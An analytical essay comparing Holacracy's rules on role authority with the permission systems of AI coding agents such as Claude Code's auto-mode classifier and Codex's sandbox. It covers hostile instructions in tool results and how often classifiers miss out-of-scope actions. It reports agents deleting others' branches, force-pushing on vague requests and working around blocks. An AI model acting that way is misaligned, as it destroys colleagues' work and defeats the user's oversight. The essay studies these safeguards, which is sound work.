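Holacracy's constitution has rules for when governance meetings fail to reach a resolution, although HolacracyOne's *Governance Process* says they lead "ineluctably" to one. A circle's Facilitator may declare a process breakdown if members have spent a reasonable amount of time and effort on a proposal without resolving it. A Facilitator or Secretary may also declare one when their own circle, or a circle inside it, shows a pattern of breaking the constitution's rules. Any concerned Partner can ask a Facilitator to examine an inner circle's meetings and records for such a pattern.

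The Facilitator of the circle in breakdown may then judge whether the arguments for proposals and Objections are logical and relevant, rather than only checking that they were given, as usual. The broader circle's Facilitator becomes responsible for restoring the process, may take over as Facilitator or Secretary, and may appoint an additional Circle Lead whose decisions override the existing Lead's. If the outermost circle breaks down, its own Facilitator gets all these powers because no broader circle exists.

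The powers end when the broader circle's Facilitator decides that the process is working again. If the breakdown lasts for an unreasonable time, the broader circle also counts as being in breakdown, and the Facilitator of the next circle out can step in there. These rules are the closest thing in Holacracy to a senior manager taking control, but they don't give the broader circle's Facilitator the power to write the disputed policy.

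### Deciding acts and deciding boundaries

A circle can use its governance process only to create, change, move or remove roles and policies, and to hold elections. General Company's members could use it to change the rules for the email list, but not to decide whether to send Tuesday's newsletter, which is up to Campaigns. Cowan describes operations as working in the organisation and governance as working on it. Role Leads decide on individual actions alone, while the circle's members jointly decide the limits of each role's authority.

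An organisation can let people act alone within their roles without letting them help set the boundaries. According to HolacracyOne, if an organisation hasn't adopted Article 5, which contains the governance process, its Circle Leads may change their circles' roles and policies whenever they like. OMA Lab's guide *Specific Roles* describes a "Governor" role that handles all the governance of its circle. OMA Lab created the role because whoever adopted the constitution thought shared governance would be unhealthy in the organisation's founding period. An AI agent whose user writes all its permission rules is in a similar position to the other people in that circle.

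The division between acts and boundaries suits an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in a session. People can spend an hour agreeing on a rule, and the harness can then apply it to every call without another meeting. But somebody has to notice when the rule works badly. In Holacracy, the Role Lead whose work the rule obstructs usually notices, and is responsible for trying to resolve the tension. An agent that runs into a bad deny rule may only report that it couldn't finish the task, leaving a person to work out that the rule needs to change.

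## How role-based authority worked among people at CashCo and Zappos

When a company adopts Holacracy, its staff are used to asking managers and its managers are used to answering. New rules don't remove those habits. Michael Lee, who studies organisations at the business school INSEAD, observed one American company's attempt to change them and described it in *Enacting Decentralized Authority* (2024). He calls the company CashCo, and it makes hardware for handling physical and digital currency.

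### Eighteen months at CashCo

Lee first asked to study Zappos, an online shoe retailer that had adopted Holacracy, but Zappos turned him down. He began studying CashCo six weeks after it adopted Holacracy too, and continued for 18 months. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he spent a week there every month for six months, visited every other month for the next six, and returned for a final visit. Between trips, he interviewed people and observed meetings remotely. He also analysed the company's records.

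Staff kept treating former managers as if they still had authority. When roles were unclear, workers were often unwilling to make decisions and former managers weren't ready to give up control. These habits probably reinforced each other, since a worker who waits for approval invites a former manager to give it.

CashCo dealt with this by writing roles down in more detail and constantly updating them on an online platform, where former managers and former line workers could see what they were supposed to do. Lee was most surprised by how much structure and shared work this took.

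Lee found that two kinds of practice helped. One set clear boundaries of authority and kept everyone's attention on them. The other made authority less personal, so that people saw it as coming from a role and not from their former boss. In the INSEAD Knowledge podcast *How to Dismantle Hierarchies in Teams*, Lee recommends "bounding authority" and "grounding authority", probably his names for these practices. Suppose a former engineering manager tells a Repository Steward to keep an old branch. Bounding would mean checking whether that decision belongs to the steward's role. Grounding would mean treating the instruction as a colleague's advice, because the manager's old rank no longer counts.

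CashCo's staff found these practices hard to sustain because they took time, thought and emotional effort. The company had to keep revising roles through the governance process, and people had to remember in ordinary conversation who now decided what. Lee concludes that a company can't decentralise authority just once, since old habits keep pulling it back toward hierarchy. *The human side of self-managing organizations* (2026) attributes such failures to learned helplessness, the tendency of people who have long had no control to stop trying to exert it.

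Lee's study covers only one company, CashCo, which had already chosen Holacracy. It explains how people there came to use the authority they had on paper, but it doesn't show whether the company made better decisions or more money. The study does count against the idea that detailed rules must reduce people's freedom. In *Empowering Bureaucracy*, a talk about an organisation he didn't name, Lee (2018) described how it removed managers' authority and, at the same time, defined roles much more formally. Earlier theory would predict that the formality would cancel out the added freedom. Lee argued that the formality gave employees more autonomy, because they helped write the roles, revised them often and knew where their discretion ended.

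### Zappos without managers

Zappos had about 1,500 employees when its chief executive, Tony Hsieh, decided that it was moving more slowly than it had with 150. Its human resources department began using Holacracy in early 2013, and other departments followed. *Self-managing organizations* (Lee and Edmondson, 2017) reports that the average employee went from one role to 7.4 within two years, mostly because the company described existing work in finer detail. Employees gained the authority that Holacracy gives Role Leads, but human resources leaders and senior staff still decided whom to hire and fire.

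Some employees benefited quickly. *How a Radical Shift Left Zappos Reeling* (Reingold, 2016) describes a customer service worker, Derek Noel, whose manager had blocked his move to the team that looked after the company's culture. Noel read up on Holacracy and realised, "Actually, my boss can't tell me that." By the time of the article, he had a job planning events. Zappos also began allowing dogs in the office, although Hsieh was against it. Anyone with an allergy could have stopped the idea under the old system, but the test under Holacracy was whether it was "safe enough to try", and people with allergies set up zones where dogs couldn't go.

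Former managers had a harder time. Hollie Delaney, a senior human resources manager, found she could no longer make anyone do anything and remembered thinking, "I literally have no job." Nox Voortella, a sales planner who later left, watched other managers try to rebuild their power inside the new structure. John Bunch, who led the change, admitted to NPR's Noguchi (2015) that he had sometimes wanted to "command and control things". These are individual accounts that journalists collected, but they resemble what Lee saw at CashCo.

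Zappos also had to invent rules for matters that Holacracy leaves open. It gave each employee 100 points, representing a full-time job, to divide among circles. Some employees told Reingold that their Circle Leads wouldn't approve as many points as they needed. Anyone who couldn't find enough work in other circles could end up leaving the company, so a Circle Lead could put someone's job at risk, not just their role.

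It is also hard to tell which freedoms were new. In Noguchi's NPR story, a former customer service agent said it was refreshing not to have to put customers on hold while she asked a manager's permission. But in McKinsey Quarterly's *Safe enough to try*, Hsieh says he saw Holacracy more as a way to make explicit what was already implicit in the company's culture. Service staff may therefore have had much of this freedom before 2013.

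### The departures of 2015

In March 2015, Hsieh sent employees a long memo complaining that "we haven't made fast enough progress towards self-management" (quoted by Sherman in The Business of Fashion). Zappos would effectively have no people managers after the end of April, and anyone who didn't want to commit to the change could leave with severance pay. About 18% of the staff took the offer. Reingold reports that another 11% left without it.

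In written answers to a journalist, Zappos disputed news stories that treated the departures as a rejection of Holacracy. It put total turnover for 2015 at about 30%, compared with about 20% in each of the previous two years. The offer was at least three months' pay, or a month's pay for every year worked if that came to more. The average payment was about five and a half months' pay, and people could apply to come back after a year. Zappos estimated that roughly half of those who accepted did so because the money was too good to pass up, not because of the new system.

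On that estimate, about 9% of the staff, or 135 people, may have left at least partly because of the new system. Zappos had an interest in keeping the number low, and it relied partly on exit interviews, where people about to collect severance may have held back criticism. Its point about normal turnover is stronger. In an ordinary year 20% of employees left, but in 2015 only 11% left without the payment, so many of those who took the money would probably have left soon anyway.

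Even a perfect count of dissatisfied employees wouldn't isolate Holacracy's effect, because Zappos was changing so much else. Hsieh had asked people to commit to "teal", a broader ideal from a 2014 book by the consultant Frederic Laloux, in which companies manage themselves, pursue a purpose beyond profit and let people bring their whole selves to work. In 2014, Zappos had also stopped chasing sales volume and begun to target customers who paid full price. Around the same time, it started a huge project, Super Cloud, to move its online shop onto Amazon's systems. Zappos had hired many managers for the project and expected to need fewer afterwards, partly because there would be less project work and partly because of Holacracy. Many took the offer, and some may not have known which change had ended their job.

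The company's staff survey has the same problem. Scores fell on 48 of the 58 questions that Fortune uses to rank employers, and Zappos dropped off the magazine's list for the first time in eight years. Scores were especially poor on whether managers avoided playing favourites. Yet Hsieh said Zappos had made its highest operating profits ever. To separate Holacracy's effect from that of the other changes, a researcher would need a similar company that made those changes but kept its managers, or separate results for departments that adopted Holacracy at different times. Robertson told Reingold that he doesn't judge Holacracy's success by a company's results.

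### What Zappos kept

Quartz reports that Zappos later dropped Holacracy's rigid meetings and brought back managers, but kept the nested circles. Bunch explained that the company had faced "big challenges" in its business results and wanted employees to focus on customers again.

Budgets were another problem, because money still came down from the top through one circle after another. *Zappos's Evolution* (Minnaar, 2021) describes how the company began turning its circles into small businesses in March 2017. Each needed customers, inside or outside Zappos, and couldn't spend more than it earned. The development team, for example, could charge the merchandising team for putting goods on the website. By 2019, a team could do almost anything as long as it respected the company's values, gave customers the best service it could and kept its finances healthy.

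Teams could therefore still act without approval inside set limits, but a team's budget now mattered more than the exact wording of its roles. A budget is easier for a person or a program to check because nobody has to decide what counts as a "material" impact. But it would do little to protect a colleague's work on the forty branches, since deleting them costs almost nothing.

A company can also take authority back for a while without abandoning the system. In *Democratic Deviations*, Lee and Young-Hyman (2026) compared four decentralised organisations that centralised decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. In three, leaders and workers authorised the change together, the leaders used their new powers openly, and the organisation kept its commitment to decentralised authority. In the fourth, leaders took control on their own and explained little, which undermined the commitment. Four cases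 are too few to prove that the shared decision preserved the commitment. A company could suspend an AI agent's authority at once because it wouldn't have to worry about the agent's trust, but it would need to tell the people who relied on the agent's work.

### Who held the roles at Springest

Holacracy is meant to keep authority from collecting around a few people. *Power to All or Few People* (Wurm, Mendling and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does at Springest, a Dutch online marketplace for training courses with about 60 staff. Springest follows Holacracy "by the book" and records its roles in a task-management program, from which the researchers extracted 36,645 role changes made between August 2013 and October 2020.

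They added up the days each person spent in every circle. Someone who belonged to three circles for 100 days each would have 300 days of circle time. Membership gives a person a say in a circle's governance meetings, so the total roughly measures their opportunity to influence decisions.

The totals were very unequal. Of the 186 people in the data, about 75 had no more than 1,250 days, and only a few had more than 10,000. One person had 26,566, the equivalent of belonging to ten circles at once for all seven years. Wurm and colleagues conclude that a few people had great influence over the organisation, as in most bureaucracies.

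Part of this gap comes from how it was measured. Circle time accumulates, so an employee who arrived in 2020 would have far less of it than one who had been there since 2013, even if both belonged to the same number of circles. The researchers also had no conventional company to compare with Springest and didn't measure informal influence. Their results are good evidence that Holacracy doesn't spread opportunities evenly, but they don't show whether it spreads them more evenly than ordinary management would.

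### Which difficulties an AI agent would share

An AI agent has no former rank to defend and doesn't get tired of meetings. A deny rule blocks a tool call whether a former manager or a trainee asked for it. But many decisions will fall outside such rules, and the agent might then follow whichever colleague sounds most senior, repeating the deference that Lee saw at CashCo. One remedy is to tell the agent which roles may direct it and give it a reliable way to check who fills them.

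Unclear boundaries may do more damage when the worker is an AI agent. CashCo's workers often responded to uncertainty by not deciding, which wasted time but didn't destroy anyone's work. An agent asked to "tidy" a code repository may be just as unsure what that covers and delete other people's branches.

People would also still have to keep boundaries up to date. Hsieh estimated that Zappos's organisation chart changed about 50 times a day. Springest was a much smaller company, and its log averages about 14 role changes a day, though many may have been trivial. Even if an agent reread every record before each action, people would have to decide what the records should say and enter each change promptly. If a circle moved the shared branches into a new role's domain at noon and nobody recorded it until the next morning, a programmer might hear about it from a colleague, but the agent would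 spend the afternoon relying on permission from the wrong role.

Springest's unequal circle time suggests a risk that could be greater with agents. A person's hours limit how many circles they can usefully join. But a company could add one agent to every circle at little extra cost, and if that agent misread a single word, the mistake could affect all of them. Capping the number of roles one agent may fill would limit the damage.

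## Claude Code: permission rules and human approval for a fast-acting agent

Claude Code sets written limits on what its agent may do alone, though it gives the agent no role in an organisation. Their strictness depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network need the user's approval. In the most permissive mode, almost nothing needs approval, and Anthropic's documentation recommends that mode only for isolated machines. Auto mode is a compromise in which a second language model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those that look dangerous or unauthorised.

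Anthropic first offered auto mode in March 2026. In the launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it warned that the classifier might let a risky action through when the user's intent was ambiguous. On 14 August auto mode became the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions, and in late October Anthropic began making it the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan unless the user or their organisation has chosen otherwise, so many people now work under these rules without having chosen them.

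### How auto mode sorts an agent's actions

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, and the first step that matches decides what happens:

1. The user's own allow, deny and ask rules apply first.
2. The agent may read and search files, and may edit files inside the project folder, without asking.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes most shell commands, many network requests and changes to files outside the project.

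Anthropic's engineers let the agent edit freely inside the project because people can review the edits afterwards using version control, which stores the project's history. This is reasonable for files whose latest version is in that history, but less so for work that nobody has saved there yet.

Some exceptions make these steps stricter. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because such a rule would let the agent do almost anything without the classifier's review. Narrow rules, such as one for running the project's tests, stay in force. Edits to the repository's internal records or to Claude Code's own settings go to the classifier even though the files are in the project folder, so an agent can't rewrite its own permissions unchecked. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project, Claude Code prompts the user for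 approval.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go on to the second, which reasons about them before deciding. In the design Anthropic published in March, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead to a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, because a file or web page could contain hostile instructions.

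When an agent lists the forty branches from the earlier example, their creators' names appear in a tool result. The classifier doesn't see tool results, so it has to assess the deletion without information about whose work it would destroy. Claude Code now fills one gap of this kind by checking for unsaved changes before a command that would discard them and passing the answer to the classifier.

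### What the classifier blocks

In March, the default list had more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

- Destroying or leaking data, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending internal files to an outside service.
- Weakening security, for example by turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Crossing trust boundaries, for example by running code from an unfamiliar source.
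- Bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to customers or changing shared jobs that the agent didn't create.

The current list is longer and more specific. One rule blocks the agent from deleting a lasting resource that it didn't create in the session and that the user didn't name, which would probably cover the forty branches. Anthropic has also loosened some rules. In March, sending changes straight to a repository's main branch counted as bypassing review. Auto mode now allows this by default, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, although the classifier still checks the contents of the changes.

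By August, Anthropic had added hard denials, which no request from the user can override. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denials. The other block rules are soft, meaning that a written exception or a direct, specific request from the user can override them.

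A general request isn't specific enough. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to force-push (overwrite a branch's history on the server), but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The programmer with the forty branches would have to say which ones to delete. Permission normally covers one action, so the agent needs it again next time unless the user has granted standing permission.

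Users can also narrow the agent's authority in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until that person lifts the limit, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it no longer applies. But Claude Code doesn't store the instruction as a rule, so the limit can be lost in a long session, when Claude Code may condense earlier messages to save space. A deny rule can't be lost this way.

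### What happens after a block

A blocked agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic instructs it to find a safer route and not to work around the block. Users can find it hard to express this difference. Salerno and colleagues point out that a user who refuses to let an agent read a file of passwords may still accept other approaches that need a password. They want permission tools to let users specify whether they are refusing one action or every such approach.

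After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. This escalation depends on somebody being there. In the March version, an unattended run ended when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and the agent keeps working. The change prevents a single mistaken block from ending an overnight run, but the agent may also spend the night working around a block that a person would have lifted in a minute.

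Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. An agent in Manual mode might have asked what "tidy" meant. Auto mode relies more on the classifier to catch that kind of ambiguity, and the classifier gets less information than the agent.

### Auto mode and Holacracy, rule by rule

Both systems let someone act freely within a defined space and require permission for some things beyond it.

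| | Holacracy | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Space for acting freely | A role's domain, which other roles need permission to affect | The project folder, which other people may also be changing |
| Written limits | Policies, which bind every role in a circle | Block rules, which bind only the agent |
| Actions that are hard to undo | A Role Lead who believes an effect on the circle's shared property would be hard to undo needs permission | The classifier blocks irreversible destruction unless the user specifically asked for it |
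| Who grants permission | Whoever controls the domain | The user running the session |
| No reply to a request | After a reasonable wait, silence counts as permission for an announced action | Silence never counts as permission |
| Default | A Role Lead may do anything that serves the role unless a rule forbids it | The agent is free inside the project. Beyond it, whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise |

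The last entry describes the principle Anthropic gives the classifier for interpreting what a user has authorised. The system is more permissive in practice, because default exceptions let the agent make read-only web requests and install software the project already lists as necessary. The principle matters most when an action matches a block rule and the classifier has to decide whether the user asked for it.

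The two systems differ most over who can grant permission. If the programmer names all forty branches and tells Claude Code to delete them, the classifier can accept that as consent, even though some belong to colleagues. Under Holacracy's constitution, the programmer would need permission from whoever controls the branches. An organisation could add a rule against deleting other people's branches, since Anthropic lets it write block rules in ordinary prose, but the rule would work only if the classifier could identify who owned each branch.

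Claude Code handles silence more cautiously than Holacracy does. If the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. An agent that announced the same deletion under Holacracy's rules could go ahead after a reasonable wait.

Auto mode also improves on Holacracy's reversibility test, which depends on what the person acting believes. In Claude Code, a separate model makes that judgement without reading the agent's reasons for thinking an action is safe.

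Claude Code's agent can delegate part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its instructions as though a user had written them, so everything it does could look authorised. The classifier checks the assignment before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the instructions with what the real user asked for. Holacracy's circles likewise can't delegate authority over things they don't control.

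In Holacracy, a broader circle's policy overrides a role's own policy on the same domain, but in auto mode, an individual developer can add an exception that overrides one of the organisation's soft block rules. To prevent this, a company has to use a deny rule in settings that its administrators control. Anthropic can also change the default rules in a software update, as it did for the main branch, whereas a circle's members would have a chance to object to such a change.

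Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applies a technical barrier before any judgement about what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox enforced by the computer's operating system. By default, commands can write only inside the project and cannot access the network. The agent has to ask before going further, and normally a person answers. Users can send these requests to a reviewer agent instead, but OpenAI's guide to permission modes recommends starting with human approval for most tasks. In the desktop app, users must turn on automatic review before they can select it. The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, needs enough authorisation from the user for high-risk ones, and refuses critical ones. OpenAI uses a separate agent for these reviews because an agent trying to finish a task may treat a limit as one more obstacle. The sandbox also makes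 a repository's internal records read-only, so with the default settings Codex would have to ask before deleting even the programmer's own local branches.

### How well people review single actions

Anthropic based its case for auto mode on evidence that people don't review prompts carefully. It reported a 93% approval rate in March and 97% in August. By August, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks for a session or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with checks off. Without a classifier, these users would often have had no review at all.

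Prompts can also be hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information (a few reports fall into both groups). These prompts typically showed the command but not its effect on the files, so a request to run a setup script looked routine whatever the script contained.

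In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell as sessions lengthened, while the classifier's block rate stayed level.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Adding that kind of human review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have required someone to read every prompt.

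But this was Anthropic's own study, and the testers weren't risking their own code. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier more than it helped testers who had stopped reading them.

Anthropic's data from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This data has a different weakness, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. If they did, the gap would be weak evidence about which kind of review is better.

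The classifier did worse in an earlier test, in March, when Anthropic tried it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to force-push. Anthropic wrote that a person who reviews every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

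### What a classifier can't know

An independent test found much higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old branches. The requests often didn't make clear which items the agent could touch, but each task had an answer key that listed them.

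| Coding agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex, with automatic review | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These actions differed from those in Anthropic's experiment. Deleting an old file is ordinary, and it was wrong here only because the file belonged to someone else or was outside the intended part of the system. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had seen stated the rule that made the action wrong, so a careful human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess.

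Yang and colleagues then added one statement of scope to each request. For example, a statement might allow the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called Alex and to the login component. They reran the checkers on the same recorded actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of authorised actions that it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from the figure in the table because the classifier can give different results for the same action.) Codex and Qwen Code also improved a great deal. Using a more capable model as the checker didn't reliably help.

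When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope written down, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94% of its tasks in the correct state, up from 25%.

This is the best evidence so far that a written domain would help an AI agent, because the statements, like a domain, specified what belonged to whom. But Yang and colleagues took the statements from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, and didn't test any with gaps or mistakes. The tasks also came from a deliberately vague benchmark. A real team would have to write its own statements and keep them up to date, which CashCo's staff found tiring even when only people were involved.

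A checker needs facts about ownership as well as rules. Some commands identify a job only by a number, and the agent learns who owns the job from an earlier tool result. In tests that used a common procedure with several models, checkers that had the scope statement missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without those results and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds tool results to protect the classifier from hostile text, but this also hides the kind of information that a domain rule depends on.

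Under Holacracy, changing another role's domain requires permission, even if the change is easy to undo. Codex's reviewer, which rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is, made a mistake that this rule would have forbidden. In one run with the scope written down, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them. For 15 of those 16, it mentioned in its reasons that the action was reversible, limited or small.

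A reviewer can also misjudge an action because its effects are hidden. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to deploy a project with a particular tool. The tool also replaced one of the project's source files with a comment, and Claude Code's auto mode let the command run. An experimental checker blocked the command after using a sandbox to produce a short report of its effects. The agent then copied the files itself and finished the job safely. Such a report could also help people, who could read what would change instead of working it out from the command.

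### Why waiting for objections fails at an agent's pace

Suppose four agents take 300 actions each in a day. A person who spent 20 seconds reviewing each of the 1,200 actions would need 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is most of a working day. Twenty seconds isn't long to work out what an unfamiliar script will do, and at a minute each, the reviews would take 20 hours.

Removing the harmless prompts helps, but perhaps not enough. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting commands run automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A cut of that size would leave 192 of the 1,200 actions for a person to review, which would take a little over an hour. But after fifty prompts, Anthropic's testers were already refusing only one dangerous command in twenty.

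A program can keep up more easily. The experimental checker in *Shall We Approve?* had a median delay of 3.2 seconds. At that rate, 1,200 checks would take just over an hour in total, or about 16 minutes for each agent, without taking up anyone's attention.

Holacracy's announcement procedure would be slower than having a person approve every action. After each announcement, the agent would have to wait long enough for a colleague to notice the message. If that took ten minutes, an agent that announced 300 actions one after another would spend 50 hours waiting. It couldn't announce them all at once, because it often chooses an action only after seeing the result of the previous one. A ten-second wait would reduce the total to 50 minutes, but hardly anyone could read a message, think about it and object that quickly.

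Any colleague who controlled a domain might have to read all 1,200 announcements to find the few that affected it. At 20 seconds per announcement, five such people would need more than 33 hours in total to read one day's messages. They couldn't divide the work, as people who approve prompts can, because an announcement is useful only if everyone it might affect reads it.

The procedure could still work for rare actions. If only 12 of the 1,200 actions affected a colleague's property, the agents could announce those 12, wait ten minutes for each and do other work in the meantime. A classifier, or a rule clear enough for the harness to apply, would first have to pick out the 12 quickly, without a person reading the rest.

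### Reviewing plans instead of actions

People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes what it will do before it edits anything. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission requests for single actions. Some other agents also ask people to approve a plan instead of each step.

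The gap fits the idea that people should focus on boundaries and leave individual acts to rules. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, while changing direction is still easy, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work already under way and often shows only a command.

But we can't conclude from the figures that people catch more danger in plans. People may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem or because they have thought of something better, and in Claude Code rejecting a plan mostly means asking the agent to revise it. Most single actions are harmless, so a low rejection rate may be correct for them. People who choose plan mode may also already be more careful. A fairer test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how many noticed it.

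Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give their agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. This is a stated preference, and many of the same developers approve some actions without looking closely.

A plan describes what the agent intends to do this time, while a domain or a deny rule limits what the agent may do regardless of its intentions. When the programmer approves a plan in Claude Code, the session moves into another permission mode, which may be auto mode. If the plan were to delete forty old branches, the programmer would see the number before any were deleted. But the programmer wouldn't learn from the plan that one branch held the only copy of a colleague's work unless the agent had checked, and would still need a separate rule to protect that branch in the next session.

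## Corporate Rebels: an AI agent in a company role, and the problem of consent

Corporate Rebels studies self-managing companies and sells courses on how to become one. It divides its own work into written roles, and its co-founder, Pim de Morree, held several, including researcher, writer and finance reporter. As finance reporter, he spent about two hours a month gathering and arranging the company's figures and sharing them with the team. He disliked the work and thought he was bad at it. In spring 2026 he gave most of it to Claude, as he explains in *Automate repetitive tasks with AI* (2026).

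The company already kept each role's purpose, responsibilities and holder in Nestr, a program for organisations that work this way. De Morree connected Claude to Nestr, then answered questions about what the role does, what information it needs, what it produces and where the result should go. The setup took him less than an hour. Each month the agent now drafts the report and asks him to check it, which takes him five minutes. It then posts the report in Basecamp, the company's internal communication tool.

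The case is good evidence that a written role can serve as an agent's brief. De Morree contrasts a written role with a job title such as "Marketing Manager", which could mean a hundred things at a hundred companies. But he still had to answer questions before the agent could start. A Holacracy role would leave similar gaps, since it needn't specify where the figures are or who should receive the report.

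The case provides much less evidence about authority. The agent has one task a month, and a person checks the result before colleagues see it and could correct a wrong figure the next day. Only De Morree judges how well the arrangement works. He gives no count of errors, and his article advertises the company's course. Five minutes of checking is long enough to notice a missing section, but probably not to compare every figure with the accounts. A colleague could test this by putting wrong figures in a few drafts and counting how many the reviewer catches.

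The role also describes the agent's work without necessarily limiting its access. According to Nestr's documentation for its AI connector, updated in August 2026, an assistant connected through a user's login can reach whatever that user can, while one connected with an API key, a kind of password for programs, can reach the company's whole workspace regardless of the user's permissions. An agent that logged in as de Morree to write the finance report could therefore also edit his records as a researcher. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) describes charts that could track AI agents' system access and spending authority as well as their places in the organization. Such a chart would at least show where an agent's access exceeds its role.

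### Reversing Holacracy's default

Joost Schouten of Nestr had already argued in *Ethical AI and Self-Organization* for tighter limits on AI than on people. Corporate Rebels published his article on 19 November 2023, before Claude Code existed.

Self-managing organisations encourage people to do whatever furthers their role unless a rule forbids it. Schouten thinks AI should instead act only when someone asks it to or has permitted it to act independently. It could suggest tasks and role changes, but people would decide on them. Even an AI with permission to act alone should work within a role that people are accountable for. Everyone who deals with the organisation should be able to see which work AI did and for which role.

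Suppose the finance reporter's purpose were "healthy company finances". A person in the role could email a customer about an unpaid invoice unless a rule prevented it. Under Schouten's default, an agent would have to wait until somebody asked for the email or gave it permission to send such emails.

Nestr makes software for recording roles, so it gains if companies decide that AI needs written roles. Schouten openly calls AI an opportunity for self-organisation. Nestr's commercial interest doesn't explain the reversed default, which restricts what its customers can do with AI. But Schouten's worries are mostly about society, such as misinformation and gains that go only to shareholders. They aren't evidence that an agent would misuse a broad role. The tests by Yang and colleagues support the reversal better, because the agents they tested stopped overstepping once a request included a written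 scope.

The hard part is deciding how much a permission covers. This problem has long arisen in law with human agents, people who act on someone else's behalf. Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that these agents have implied authority to do what they reasonably understand a task to need. Suppose an employer asks someone to send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for up to $100. That person could probably choose a $95 courier over a $75 one that seemed less reliable. If they spent $150, they might have to pay the extra $50 themselves.

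An AI agent also needs some implied authority, or it would have to ask which courier to use. Schouten's default is therefore most useful for preventing actions that nobody requested, and less useful when a request is vague, such as "tidy".

### People and agents in one network

Corporate Rebels, which published Schouten, takes a more welcoming view in its newsletter *Why the most human-centric companies are the most AI-ready*. It imagines organisations as networks of "autonomous actors, some biological, some digital", all working within shared constraints. Conventional hierarchies depend on what a few experienced people "just know", which an agent can't look up. Decentralised companies such as Viisi, a Dutch financial services firm, have written down their roles and boundaries for people, and a language model can read the same records. The newsletter reports early versions of such networks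 in several companies but doesn't describe any.

Colleagues in these companies restrain one another informally. They challenge weak decisions, and they care about their reputations and about belonging. An agent doesn't fear embarrassment, so Corporate Rebels concedes that it will need more explicit boundaries than a person does.

This brings the newsletter close to Schouten, and it raises a problem with copying Holacracy's rules. Those rules give unwritten expectations no force, but people have them anyway. Someone who announced twenty doubtful plans in a week would annoy their colleagues and probably stop. A rule that works well among people may therefore fail for an agent, because unwritten expectations also restrain people.

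The remaining disagreement is whether an agent should be a participant in its own right or always work for a person who answers for it. Giving AI more power doesn't settle that. The United Nations University describes companies where AI takes over all the coordination that managers used to do, but where "Directly Responsible Individuals" still assemble their own teams and are personally accountable for the results.

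### Who fills the role when an agent does the work

Holacracy's constitution is closer to Schouten on this point. It defines a role as something "a person can fill". Only Partners, who have agreed to abide by the constitution, can be full members of a circle. Non-Partners can also fill roles, but the constitution has no rule for software. A company could interpret de Morree's arrangement in several ways.

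| Arrangement | Who leads the role | Who speaks for it in governance |
|---|---|---|
| De Morree keeps the role and uses Claude as a tool | De Morree | De Morree |
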